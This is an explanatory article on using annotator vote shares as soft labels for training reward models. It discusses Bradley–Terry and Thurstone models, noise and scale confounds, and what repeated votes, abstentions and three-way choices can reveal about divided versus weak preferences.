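# Vote Shares as Training Labels: Annotator Disagreement and Strength of Preference

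## What is a soft preference label?

A soft preference label is a number between 0 and 1 that records how far a group of people favoured one AI response over another. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, pay people called annotators to read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. If six out of ten annotators pick response A, the vote share for A is 0.6, and a developer can use that number as a training label. Developers more commonly use a hard label, which records only which response won and is the same whether the vote was six to four or ten to none.

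A soft label keeps the split, but it is unclear what the split measures. When six of ten annotators choose A and four choose B, all ten may find A slightly better, and some chose B by mistake. The two groups may instead want different things from a chatbot, or several annotators may have had no preference and picked one anyway. The label is 0.6 in each case, and the training calculation uses only that number.

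### From comparisons to a trained model

Comparison suits tasks that have no answer key. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training from human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. No test can answer that, but most readers can choose, including those who could not have written either poem.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such choices to improve a chatbot. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the method that later work built on, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors also ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers split these rankings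 into pairs. They used the pairs to train a reward model, a language model whose last layer is replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score of a response. Finally, GPT-3 generated answers to 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted GPT-3 to make high-scoring answers more likely.

That last step needs a limit, because a reward model only approximates people's judgments and a language model can drift towards text that scores well but reads badly. The algorithm therefore maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with the size of the penalty set by a coefficient β. In the ideal solution, if A scores higher than B by an amount *d*, training multiplies the odds of producing A rather than B by exp(*d*/β). With β at 1, a gap of 0.405 raises the odds by half. With β at 0.1, the same gap raises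 them about 58-fold. So the size of the difference between two scores matters, as well as its sign.

RLHF is now only part of this stage of training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised up to November 2026, lists preference training as one of three parts, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. AI models now also supply many of the comparisons, although according to Lambert the leading laboratories still regard human judgments as a competitive advantage.

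### The Bradley–Terry model

To get scores out of choices, a developer has to assume something about how the two are related. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If *a* and *b* are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A chosen over B) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*)))

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the reward gap, *d* = *a* − *b*. The probability depends only on this gap, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. If the gap is zero, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. If the gap is 1, the higher-scoring response has about a 73% chance.

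The formula also runs backwards. If *p* is the probability that an annotator chooses A, then *p*/(1 − *p*) = exp(*d*), and so

*d* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*))

with the natural logarithm. The gap is the log odds of the choice. For a vote share of 0.6 the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the gap is log 1.5 = 0.405. A share of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 1.10 and a share of 0.9 to one of 2.20. A unanimous vote corresponds to no finite gap at all.

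Fitting a reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Six votes for A and four for B have a probability proportional to *p*⁶(1 − *p*)⁴, which is highest at *p* = 0.6. Under the standard loss, ten separate hard labels and a single soft label of 0.6 have the same best fit, a score gap of 0.405, though other losses treat the soft label differently. If the developer enters only the majority result, "A won", the four votes for B are lost, and nothing in that pair's data stops the gap from growing. A real reward model fits many thousands of pairs with one set of weights, so it will usually land near these values but not exactly on them.

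*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, recommends the Bradley–Terry model because it yields a simple loss, but warns that it does not capture every source of variation in preferences. The book also describes a reward model as a proxy, not an absolute measuring device.

### What a split vote is made of

*Judging with Confidence* (2025) assigns each annotator a probability of choosing response A over response B. The vote share estimates the average of these probabilities across the population the annotators come from. If every probability is 0 or 1, each person has a fixed judgment, and an average of 0.6 means that 60% of people prefer A. But the average is also 0.6 if every person has a probability of 0.6 and would sometimes answer differently if asked again.

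*Divided preferences* are lasting differences between people about which response is better. *Choice noise* is variation in one person's choice when they are asked the same question again. *Strength of preference*, or preference intensity, is how much better one person finds one response than another. It is distinct from both, and someone can pick A every time but hardly care. Economists express strength through *utility*, a number for how good a response is to one person, so a strong preference is a large difference in utility. *Average utility* is the average of several people's utilities, and it makes sense only if those utilities are on the same scale.

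Researchers disagree on whether a soft label measures the strength of a preference or the division of opinion among annotators. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) defines the label as an estimate of the probability that one response beats the other, obtained for example by averaging several people's yes-or-no votes. Although the paper starts from the observation that preferences vary between individuals, it treats two responses with a label of 0.5 as equally good, and its training method gives such pairs almost no influence. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) treat the same fraction as the share of people who prefer a response. They train several reward models one after another, each on the error that the earlier ones leave, so that the share of models favouring a response comes close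 to the share of annotators who do. In their view, giving a pair at 0.5 a single score would hide the preferences of half the population.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical. In *Position*, they argue that some recorded choices express no preference, because annotators must answer even when they have no opinion. In their data, leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. They still expect most people's choices to be stable when one response is clearly better.

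### Three panels, one vote

To illustrate the difference, suppose three panels of ten people each judge a pair of responses, and six people on each panel vote for A. Assume, generously, that one scale measures everyone's utility in Bradley–Terry units.

In panel 1, the two responses are nearly the same, and all ten people find A better by 0.4. They choose with logistic noise, so each picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.4)), or 0.599. Six votes for A is the most likely result, but it happens only about a quarter of the time.

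In panel 2, response A explains a technical term. Six of the ten people don't know the term and prefer A by 5. The other four know it, find the explanation slightly tedious and prefer B by 0.5. Everyone always chooses the response they prefer. The mean difference in utility is (6 × 5 − 4 × 0.5)/10 = +2.8.

In panel 3, response A contains a joke. Six people mildly enjoy it and prefer A by 0.5, while four find it insulting and prefer B by 5. Again there is no noise. The mean preference for A is (6 × 0.5 − 4 × 5)/10 = −1.7.

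| Panel | Preferences | Votes for A | Mean utility of A minus B | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten prefer A by 0.4, with logistic noise | 6 of 10 | +0.4 | 0.405 |
| 2 | Six prefer A by 5, four prefer B by 0.5 | 6 of 10 | +2.8 | 0.405 |
| 3 | Six prefer A by 0.5, four prefer B by 5 | 6 of 10 | −1.7 | 0.405 |

The fitted gap agrees with the mean only in panel 1, where the people are identical and their noise has exactly the form that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. It is about seven times too small for the technical term and has the wrong sign for the joke.

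The error carries over to the language model. With β at 1, training on the fitted gap multiplies the odds of A over B by 1.5 in every case. Training on average utility would instead multiply them by about 16 for the technical term and by 0.18 for the joke, so the model would learn to leave the joke out. But a developer who wants to please as many people as possible should keep the joke, and the vote share is all the information needed for that goal.

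### Shares that nobody counted

Most datasets have fewer than ten votes per pair. Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons labelled by one contractor to save money, even though any two of their contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. If every pair had the same split, that rate would imply votes of roughly 84 to 16. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses MultiPref, which has four judgments for each pair, two from experts and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It trains on only one of the four, chosen at random, to imitate how developers normally collect data.

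Even when a comparison has several judgments, they often become a single hard label. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes the majority vote as standard practice. Majority voting can be justified if disagreement is mostly error. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), for example, taking the most common answer of three annotators raised their agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Individual annotators sometimes also report how strongly they feel, on five- or eight-point scales running from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Lambert notes that most developers reduce these answers to a winner and a loser before training.

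A share computed from a few votes is coarse and noisy. Four annotators can produce a share of 0.5 or 0.75 but not 0.6. With ten annotators and a true share of 0.6, the standard error is about 0.15, and shares within one standard error of the true value correspond to reward gaps from −0.2 to 1.1. A six-to-four vote is therefore weak evidence that the wider population favours A.

When each pair gets only one judgment, its label is 1 or 0 rather than a vote share. The reward model still produces intermediate probabilities because it uses the same weights for similar pairs. For example, annotators might compare a short answer with a fuller one on a thousand prompts, with one vote per prompt, and choose the fuller answer 600 times. If nothing in the text helps predict which answer won, the best fit is a reward gap of 0.405 on every pair, which gives the fuller answer a 0.6 probability of winning.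 The model would predict the same for a new pair of the same kind that nobody has voted on.

Some research takes its soft labels directly from this source. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) computed preference probabilities for four public datasets from scores, which came from existing reward models for two of the datasets and from GPT-4 for another. For the two with reward-model scores, it then corrected the probabilities by sorting pairs into bins and replacing each prediction with the proportion of wins in its bin, based on the recorded choices. After such a correction, the favoured response does win in about 60% of the pairs marked 0.6, but this proportion describes the whole bin and doesn't show how annotators would split on any one pair. They might split six to four on every pair, or they might vote unanimously for the favoured response on 60% of the pairs and unanimously for the other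 on the rest.

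## When does a vote share reveal strength of preference?

The best case for reading a vote share as strength of preference comes from psychology, where researchers have long measured the size of a difference by how often people notice it. People waver more when two options are close, so the rate at which they choose A should indicate how far A is ahead.

### Thurstone's law

The argument goes back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to explain, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, why an observer who repeatedly compares the same two weights, shades of grey or handwriting samples doesn't always give the same answer. Thurstone supposed that each look at an object gives a slightly different impression, and he spaced his scale so that these impressions form a bell curve around a typical value. The observer picks whichever object seems better on that look. The object with the higher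 typical value wins almost every time if the gap between the typical values is large relative to the spread of the impressions, but it often loses if the two curves overlap heavily.

Let S_A and S_B be the typical values, σ_A and σ_B the standard deviations of the impressions, and *r* the correlation between the two impressions in a single judgment. Let *x* be the point on the standard bell curve that matches the share of judgments for A: 0 for a share of 0.5, 0.25 for 0.6 and 1.28 for 0.9. The law is then

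S_A − S_B = *x* · √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2*r*σ_Aσ_B)

The vote share gives only *x*. To calculate the difference, a researcher also needs the square root, which is the amount of noise in the comparison. Case V, the simplest of Thurstone's five versions of the law, assumes that the correlation is zero and all the spreads are equal, so the difference is 1.41*x*. Thurstone wrote that the assumption of equal spreads "should not be made without experimental test".

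In *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, Thurstone describes the ideal case as one person judging each pair several hundred times. To use a group instead, with one judgment per person, he had to assume that the group's impressions also form a single bell curve. He thought this assumption was safe for handwriting unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about particular features. The panel that divided over a joke in the previous section is split in this way.

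### From choice frequencies to utility

Bradley and Terry reached almost the same curve in 1952 in a different way. They wanted to analyse taste tests, where no instrument can measure quality. In *Paired Comparisons*, Bradley (1982) describes their model as a heuristic extension of the ordinary statistics of yes-or-no trials.

In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce derived the same model by assuming that the odds of choosing A over B stay the same whatever else is on offer. This assumption is known as Luce's choice axiom. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) explains this derivation and more than twenty others. The model implies that odds multiply. If people choose A over B 60% of the time (odds of 1.5) and B over C 75% of the time (odds of 3), they should choose A over C with odds of 4.5, or about 82% of the time.

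Researchers can check such predictions. Bradley fitted the model to 372 comparisons of four variants of one product and found no reason to doubt it. In his experience, the model usually fitted data from food research and consumer testing well. If a few scores can account for the results of many pairings, those scores reflect something stable about how people choose.

Economists gave the scores a meaning. In the random utility model, which McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces back to Thurstone, a person's utility for each option has a stable part *u* and a random part, and the person picks the option with the higher total. If *s* is the size of the noise, the totals are

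U_A = *u*_A + *s*·*e*_A and U_B = *u*_B + *s*·*e*_B

and the person chooses A when *e*_B − *e*_A is less than (*u*_A − *u*_B)/*s*. Suppose the two random terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. This would be a natural choice if an impression depended on the strongest of many small stimuli, whereas averaging the stimuli would lead to Thurstone's normal curve. The difference between two Gumbel draws follows the logistic curve, so

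*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*u*_A − *u*_B)/*s*))

and therefore

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = (*u*_A − *u*_B)/*s*

When *s* = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In *Logit*, Train (2003) credits Marley with deriving this formula from Gumbel noise and McFadden with proving the converse.

McFadden also points out that the random terms can represent either noise in one person's choices or lasting differences between people, and the mathematics is the same in both cases.

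### What has to hold

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what developers assume when they apply the formula to annotators. They assume that every response has one true utility, and that each annotator adds a personal bias to each response's utility and picks the response with the higher total. They also assume that the differences between an annotator's biases for the two responses are independent draws from the same logistic distribution, whatever the prompt and the responses.

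Under these conditions, a vote share reveals strength of preference. A pair with a share of 0.8 has a larger difference in utility than a pair with 0.6, and the log odds give the ratio of the two differences, about 3.4 to 1. Even without the logistic formula, a higher share still means a larger difference, as long as a single rising curve links the size of a difference to the chance of a correct choice. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) adopt this weaker assumption in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, taking it from psychological research without testing it on annotators. It is plausible for one person, or a group with similar tastes, judging similar kinds of responses. Someone who picks the same summary nine times out of ten probably sees a bigger difference between the two summaries than someone who keeps switching.

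The assumption of one shared utility failed in an example that Bradley and Terry themselves published in 1952. Two judges tasted roast pork from hogs raised on three diets, and each judge compared every pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of its ten comparisons, and the second chose it in seven. The pooled votes showed little difference between the diets, because most of the variation came from disagreement between the judges.

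Votes must also be independent. If annotators follow the same instructions or share a habit, such as rewarding length without reading closely, they make the same mistakes. With a correlation of 0.2 between any two votes, ten votes carry about as much information as 3.6 independent ones. Adding votes then makes the share more precise but doesn't remove the shared mistakes. Asking one person the same question repeatedly raises a different problem, because people can remember which of two poems they chose last time, but not which of two nearly identical weights.

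### The scale confound

In the formula, the vote share depends only on the ratio of the utility difference to the noise. A difference of 1 with noise of 1 gives a share of 0.73, and so does a difference of 10 with noise of 10. Economists call this the scale confound, and no number of votes on the pair can separate the utility difference from the noise.

In *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (1927), Thurstone showed that two differences can be unequal even if people notice them equally often, although most researchers took it as obvious that such differences are equal. In his counterexample, three samples of handwriting, A, B and C, are each better than the last but also harder to judge, so the spread of impressions grows by half at each step. If B is better than A by 1 unit and C is better than B by 1.5 units, judges will prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time. Equal differences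 can also produce unequal vote shares. If B and C are equally good but C is harder to judge, B might beat A in 90 or 95% of judgments and C might beat A in only 70 or 80%.

The usual remedy is to fix the scale of the noise by convention. Sun and colleagues note that the noise constant can be absorbed into the utilities. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides, *Multinomial logit*, set the scale parameter to 1 and warn that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". The convention does no harm if the noise is the same everywhere. If it isn't, a large score may reflect a strong preference or merely a consistent chooser. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* discusses the argument that much of the apparent variation in consumers' tastes comes from some people choosing more randomly than others. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for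 Discrete Choice Analysis*, use two choice experiments to show that reported estimates change with arbitrary decisions about how to fix the scale, and they give examples of published papers that misread such estimates.

Comparing more samples with one another can recover part of the missing information. Thurstone counted equations and unknowns for the case where impressions are uncorrelated and their spreads are not too different. He found that four samples, compared in all six pairs, are just enough to estimate how noisy each sample is relative to the others, though the unit of the scale is still arbitrary. Two responses to one prompt yield only one share, which is not enough to estimate both the difference in quality and the relative noise.

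Noise probably varies across judgments of chatbot responses, because two one-line answers are easier to compare than two long legal explanations. It also depends on how similar the options are. In McFadden's example, a choice between a bicycle and a pony depends on tastes that vary widely, such as a liking for animals. When two bicycles differ only in colour and trim, those tastes apply equally to both, so the choice depends on small details.

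The correlation *r* in Thurstone's law represents the same cancellation. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.3, and the impressions of each have a spread of 1. If the responses are unrelated and *r* is 0, A wins 58% of the time. If B is a copy of A with one small flaw, an annotator's mood and tastes affect both almost equally, so *r* is close to 1. At an *r* of 0.99, A wins 98% of the time. The difference in quality is 0.3 in both cases, but a Bradley–Terry fit would assign a reward gap of 0.34 to the first pair and about 4 to the second.

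### Near-unanimous votes

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with higher stakes. In one pair of responses, the only difference is an obvious spelling error. In a second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Annotators would choose the better response almost every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two differences as equally important.

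Unequal noise explains part of this, since the two spellings are otherwise the same. But large differences are hard to tell apart even when the noise is equal, because a vote share cannot exceed 1. The table assumes a noise scale of 1 and independent votes.

| Difference in utility | Expected share for A | Chance that ten annotators all choose A | Average votes per vote for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 4% | 4 |
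| 2 | 0.88 | 28% | 8 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 94% | 149 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 99.95% | 22,027 |

Ten votes on a pair will usually be unanimous whether the difference is 5 or 10, so a developer would need hundreds of votes on that pair to distinguish the two.

Small errors in a share also matter more near the ends of the range. Raising the share from 0.50 to 0.51 increases the reward gap by 0.04, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 increases the gap by 0.70. Thurstone therefore gave extreme shares less weight when he fitted his scales, and Sun and colleagues recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. The extreme case, where one item always beats another and the estimates run to the edge of the possible range, is common in preference data, although Bradley considered it rare in practice. If annotators split 84 to 16 on every pair, as the agreement rate among Ouyang and colleagues' contractors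 would imply, a group of four would still vote unanimously on about half the pairs.

Sun and colleagues (2025) argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate gaps because it only has to put responses in the right order. That is enough when a system generates several answers to one prompt and returns the highest-scoring one, but not when training improves some answers at the expense of others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples through a run of direct preference optimization, a method that trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The overall loss fell, but 27% of the prompts had a higher loss than at the start. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much each answer matters, which can't be determined from the order of responses within each prompt.

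### Small panels

Suppose three out of four annotators choose A. The natural estimate of the share is 0.75, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.19 to 0.99. In reward units, the interval runs from a gap of 1.4 in favour of B to a gap of 5.1 in favour of A. The vote is therefore compatible both with a clear preference for B across the wider population and with near-unanimous support for A.

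Collecting more votes improves the estimate slowly. Estimating a share of 0.6 to within 0.05 either way takes about 370 votes on the pair, and even then the reward gap could be anywhere between 0.20 and 0.62. Public rankings of chatbots can reach such numbers because they compare a small set of systems repeatedly. The Chatbot Arena data that Sun and colleagues describe contain 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, or more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, by contrast, each response typically appears in one comparison.

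Training a reward model on many similar pairs reduces its sampling error, but it can't recover differences in noise or importance that aren't reflected in the votes.

### Noticing a difference and caring about it

How easily people notice a difference is separate from how much it matters to them. Someone offered 100 dollars or 101 dollars will take the larger sum every time but hardly care about the extra dollar. The same person may go back and forth for weeks between two jobs, even though one would make them much happier. If we measured strength of preference by choice frequency, the preference for the extra dollar would appear far stronger than the preference for the better job.

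Thurstone's scale is meant to work this way. Its unit is the spread of the impressions, so a distance on the scale measures how reliably an observer can tell two things apart, which is what Thurstone wanted to know about weights and shades of grey. When training treats a larger gap between a reward model's scores as a larger benefit, it uses the same kind of number for a different purpose. Whitfill and Slocum therefore ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response.

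The risk that a vote share misrepresents strength of preference is greatest where annotators can't see what is at stake. Suppose two answers recommend different doses of a drug, and only one dose is safe. Annotators without medical training might split almost evenly, and the fitted reward gap would be close to zero. A panel of pharmacists would choose the safe dose unanimously, but they would also unanimously choose the correctly spelled version of a harmless sentence, so their vote shares wouldn't show that the choice of dose matters far more.

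## Can votes alone tell weak preferences from divided ones?

Votes on a pair of responses can't show whether the voters were unsure or divided, however many people vote. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if unlimited data of a given kind would reveal it, and anonymous votes on one pair identify only the vote share. Developers can recover some of the missing information by asking the same people again, letting them abstain, or showing them three responses at once.

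### Many populations, one share

Suppose a developer picks annotators at random and takes one vote from each. If *p*_i is the probability that person *i* chooses response A, the vote share estimates the average over the *N* people in the population:

*p* = (*p*_1 + *p*_2 + … + *p*_N)/*N*

An average vote share of 0.6 for A could come from annotators who each choose A 60% of the time, or from a group in which 60% always choose A and the rest never do. It could also come from a group in which half choose A 90% of the time and half choose it 30% of the time.

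The scatter of the votes doesn't distinguish the three populations either. In each one, a randomly chosen person votes for A with probability 0.6. Ten people chosen this way split six to four for A about 25% of the time, and all ten vote for A about 0.6% of the time.

Economists have the same problem with inconsistent choices, because people may be making mistakes in pursuing one preference or deliberately pursuing several. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, addresses this by assuming that only a few preferences produced the data, then looking for an explanation that keeps both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices small.

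A full preference dataset provides the same kind of information about each pair of responses, namely the probability that one beats the other for a given prompt. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) call these probabilities the conditional preference distribution in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* If the probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry formula, standard training recovers them, given enough data and a flexible enough reward model. Otherwise, training finds the closest probabilities that the model can represent, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often.

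Even the best-fitting scores can describe people's preferences poorly. Suppose a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. If each pair appears equally often in the dataset, the best-fitting scores are the same for all three responses and predict an even split on every pair, although everyone has a definite ranking.

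Even a perfect fit recovers only averages over people.

### Direction, persistent disagreement and ties

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out exactly how much the average leaves undetermined. In its model, a person who reads two responses prefers A, prefers B or has no strict preference. The last category covers ties, abstentions, refusals and responses that the person can't compare. Each person has a fixed chance of each reaction but may react differently on different occasions.

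For each person, let *a* be the chance of no strict preference, and let *m* be the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B. Three quantities then describe the population:

- μ, the average direction, is the mean of *m*. It runs from −1, if everyone always prefers B, to +1, if everyone always prefers A.
- τ, the persistent disagreement, is the variance of *m* between people. It measures divided preferences and leaves out choice noise.
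- α is the mean of *a*, the proportion of reactions that express no strict preference.

The model assumes that annotators who must choose without a preference toss a fair coin, so

P(A chosen) = (1 + μ)/2

A vote share of 0.6 therefore means that μ is 0.2. Neither τ nor α appears in the formula, so votes reveal nothing about them beyond the limits that μ imposes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that τ and α can take any non-negative values for which

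α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

The limit on α holds because only strict preferences contribute to the average direction. If they make up a proportion 1 − α of all reactions, the average direction can't exceed 1 − α in size. The limit on τ holds because *m* lies between −1 and 1, so *m*² is no larger than |*m*|, which is no larger than 1 − *a*. The average of *m*² is therefore at most 1 − α, and the variance, which is that average minus μ², is at most 1 − α − μ².

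The proof then constructs a population for every permitted combination. If everyone has the same *m* and *a*, τ is zero. If each person always prefers A, always prefers B or never has a preference, τ reaches its upper limit. Mixtures of these two populations give every value in between.

When A's vote share is 0.6, α can be anything from 0 to 0.8. When α is 0.8, 20% of people prefer A and the other 80% have no preference. Half of that 80% pick A by chance, which brings A's share to 60%.

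An even split allows three extreme cases:

| Population | Forced votes for A | People who contradict themselves if asked twice | People who abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's preference changes at random each time | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

These cases call for different decisions. A developer might average out random variation, train different models for people with lasting differences, and ask for more information when nobody has a preference. But a test that uses only forced votes to decide between two of these populations does no better than guessing, even with a million votes, because its error rates under the two must add up to 100%.

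The result also depends on the assumption that people with no preference are equally likely to pick either option. Suppose 60% of people have no preference but always pick A because it is longer, while the other 40% prefer B. A gets 60% of the votes although everyone with a preference prefers B. Saravanan and colleagues show that if it is unknown how people break ties, votes don't identify even the average direction of their real preferences.

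### Asking the same person twice

Someone who chooses A with probability *p*_i and answers independently each time will contradict themselves with probability 2*p*_i(1 − *p*_i). Two people picked at random contradict each other with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the vote share. If everyone has the same probability, these rates are equal. If people have lasting differences, they contradict one another more often than they contradict themselves, and the gap measures the differences:

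D_different − D_same = 2 × (variance of *p*_i) = τ/2

At a vote share of 0.6, two different people disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If one person asked twice changes their answer 10% of the time, the gap between the two rates is 0.38 and persistent disagreement is 2 × 0.38 = 0.76. The maximum at this vote share is 0.96, so lasting differences between people account for about four fifths of the variation in votes.

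Repeated votes only partly determine the proportion of ties, α. In this example, α could be anything from 0 to 0.20. If α is 0, about 61% of people prefer A, 39% prefer B, and everyone picks the response they don't prefer about 5% of the time. If α is 0.20, 50% always choose A, 30% always choose B and 20% toss a coin. Both populations produce a vote share of 0.6 for A and a self-contradiction rate of 10%.

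Measuring a τ of 0.76 for a single pair with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 144 people, each asked twice, even if the vote share is already known. A dataset-wide average is easier to estimate, because the formula also holds for averages over many pairs. For example, Ouyang and colleagues' contractors disagreed on about 27% of comparisons. Their average persistent disagreement would be zero if they also contradicted themselves 27% of the time, and 0.54 if they never did. A developer could estimate where a dataset falls in this range by having annotators repeat a few hundred comparisons.

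In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Two random people can be expected to disagree at most half the time, so if the other 32% were all reversals, persistent disagreement on these pairs could average at most 2 × (0.50 − 0.32) = 0.36. But participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the changes may have been to or from a tie. The sample is also small, and the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points even if the 75 comparisons were independent.

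The formula assumes that a person's two answers are linked only by their lasting tendencies. If people remember what they chose and repeat it, they will look more consistent than they are, and the formula will overstate persistent disagreement. If they really change their minds between the two sessions, the formula will understate it. Saravanan and colleagues also caution that a lasting difference need not be a difference in values, since two annotators may each keep to a different reading of the instructions.

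### Letting annotators abstain

If people can abstain, we can directly measure both α, which is the proportion who abstain, and the average direction, which is the proportion who choose A minus the proportion who choose B. In the worked example, 20% would abstain in the population with coin-tossers, and nobody would in the population where everyone sometimes slips.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that a developer needs both abstentions and repeats to identify all three quantities. Without repeats, an even split with no abstentions could mean that the annotators are divided into two fixed camps or that they are all choosing inconsistently.

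Ties can make up much of the disagreement between annotators. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two human judges who compared AI-generated research ideas agreed in 44% of comparisons and picked opposite sides in 10%. In the remaining 46%, one judge saw a tie and the other didn't. If the judges had been forced to choose and had tossed a coin for each tie, they would have contradicted each other in at least 33% of comparisons. A developer who saw only those forced choices would see more than three times as much opposition as the judges expressed.

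A single abstain button still doesn't distinguish people who find two answers equally good from people who can't compare them, perhaps because one is more accurate and the other is kinder. Separate buttons would let a developer measure how common each reaction is. Repeating the question with an abstain button would also show whether the same people keep abstaining and whether they tend to favour one response when they do choose.

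This assumes that people use the abstain button honestly. Paid annotators may abstain to save effort, or avoid abstaining because they think their employer wants an answer.

### A test with simulated annotators

Saravanan and colleagues tested their method on 360 simulated pairs. A third had mostly choice noise, a third had high persistent disagreement, and a third had many ties. The three groups had the same vote shares, so forced votes couldn't distinguish them. For each pair, the researchers generated 512 forced votes, 2 to 64 repeated judgments, and the same number of judgments with an option to abstain.

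With forced votes alone, the rule classified every pair as noise and was right a third of the time. When repeats were added, it identified the divided pairs but still classified ties as noise. With abstentions instead of repeats, it identified the ties but classified divided preferences as noise. It reliably identified all three groups only when it had both repeats and abstentions.

The test confirms that the formulas work when their assumptions hold. It can't show whether those assumptions hold for people, because the simulated annotators answered independently and broke ties with fair coins. The researchers used no human data and trained no reward model.

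The data requirements are also far beyond current practice. Under the paper's general bound, guaranteeing a 95% chance of classifying all 360 pairs correctly would take about 81,000 forced votes and 20,000 repeated judgments on each pair. Such bounds are very conservative, but even the 512 votes in the simulation would be costly.

### Choosing among three responses

Asking people to choose the best of three responses can reveal divisions that pairwise choices hide, even if each person answers only once. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) starts from a population in which half the people have exactly the opposite tastes to the other half. If one half chooses A over B with probability 0.9, the other half does so with probability 0.1, and the average is 0.5. The average is 0.5 for every other pair too, however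 strong the tastes are.

Suppose a chatbot offers a short, a medium and a long answer, and users are split evenly between those who prefer longer answers and those who prefer shorter ones. Each user's utility changes by *b* from one length to the next, and everyone chooses with standard logistic noise. A user shown all three answers then picks the medium one with probability 1/(1 + exp(*b*) + exp(−*b*)).

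| Strength of taste, *b* | Split on any pair | Share choosing the medium answer out of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50/50 | 33% |
| 1 | 50/50 | 24% |
| 2 | 50/50 | 12% |
| 5 | 50/50 | 0.7% |

The medium answer is nobody's favourite, so it loses votes as tastes get stronger.

Chidambaram and colleagues apply a theorem, proved by economists in 2012, that single choices among three or more options identify the whole distribution of tastes if enough people choose. The theorem requires utility to be a weighted sum of known features, such as relevance and style, that vary enough across the responses. The responses people see must also be unrelated to their tastes, and extreme tastes can't be too common. Pairs can also identify the distribution if each person judges many different ones, but the number each person must judge grows with the number of features, so this is impractical for a realistic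 reward model.

Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, reach a similar result for utilities that follow a normal distribution. They study whether people who like one response also tend to like another, which would let a system predict a person's new choices from past ones. Pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations, because infinitely many correlation patterns produce the same vote shares. The correlations can be identified if people instead choose the best of three responses.

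Both results depend on assumptions about how each individual chooses. When *b* is 2, the votes for the short, medium and long answers split 44/12/44. Identical people who each choose at random with those probabilities would produce the same votes. Chidambaram and colleagues' model rules out this explanation because it assumes that each person obeys Luce's choice axiom. Under that axiom, identical people who split evenly on every pair would choose each of the three answers a third of the time. Real people may not obey the axiom. If some of them pick the middle answer as a compromise, a developer would underestimate how divided they are.

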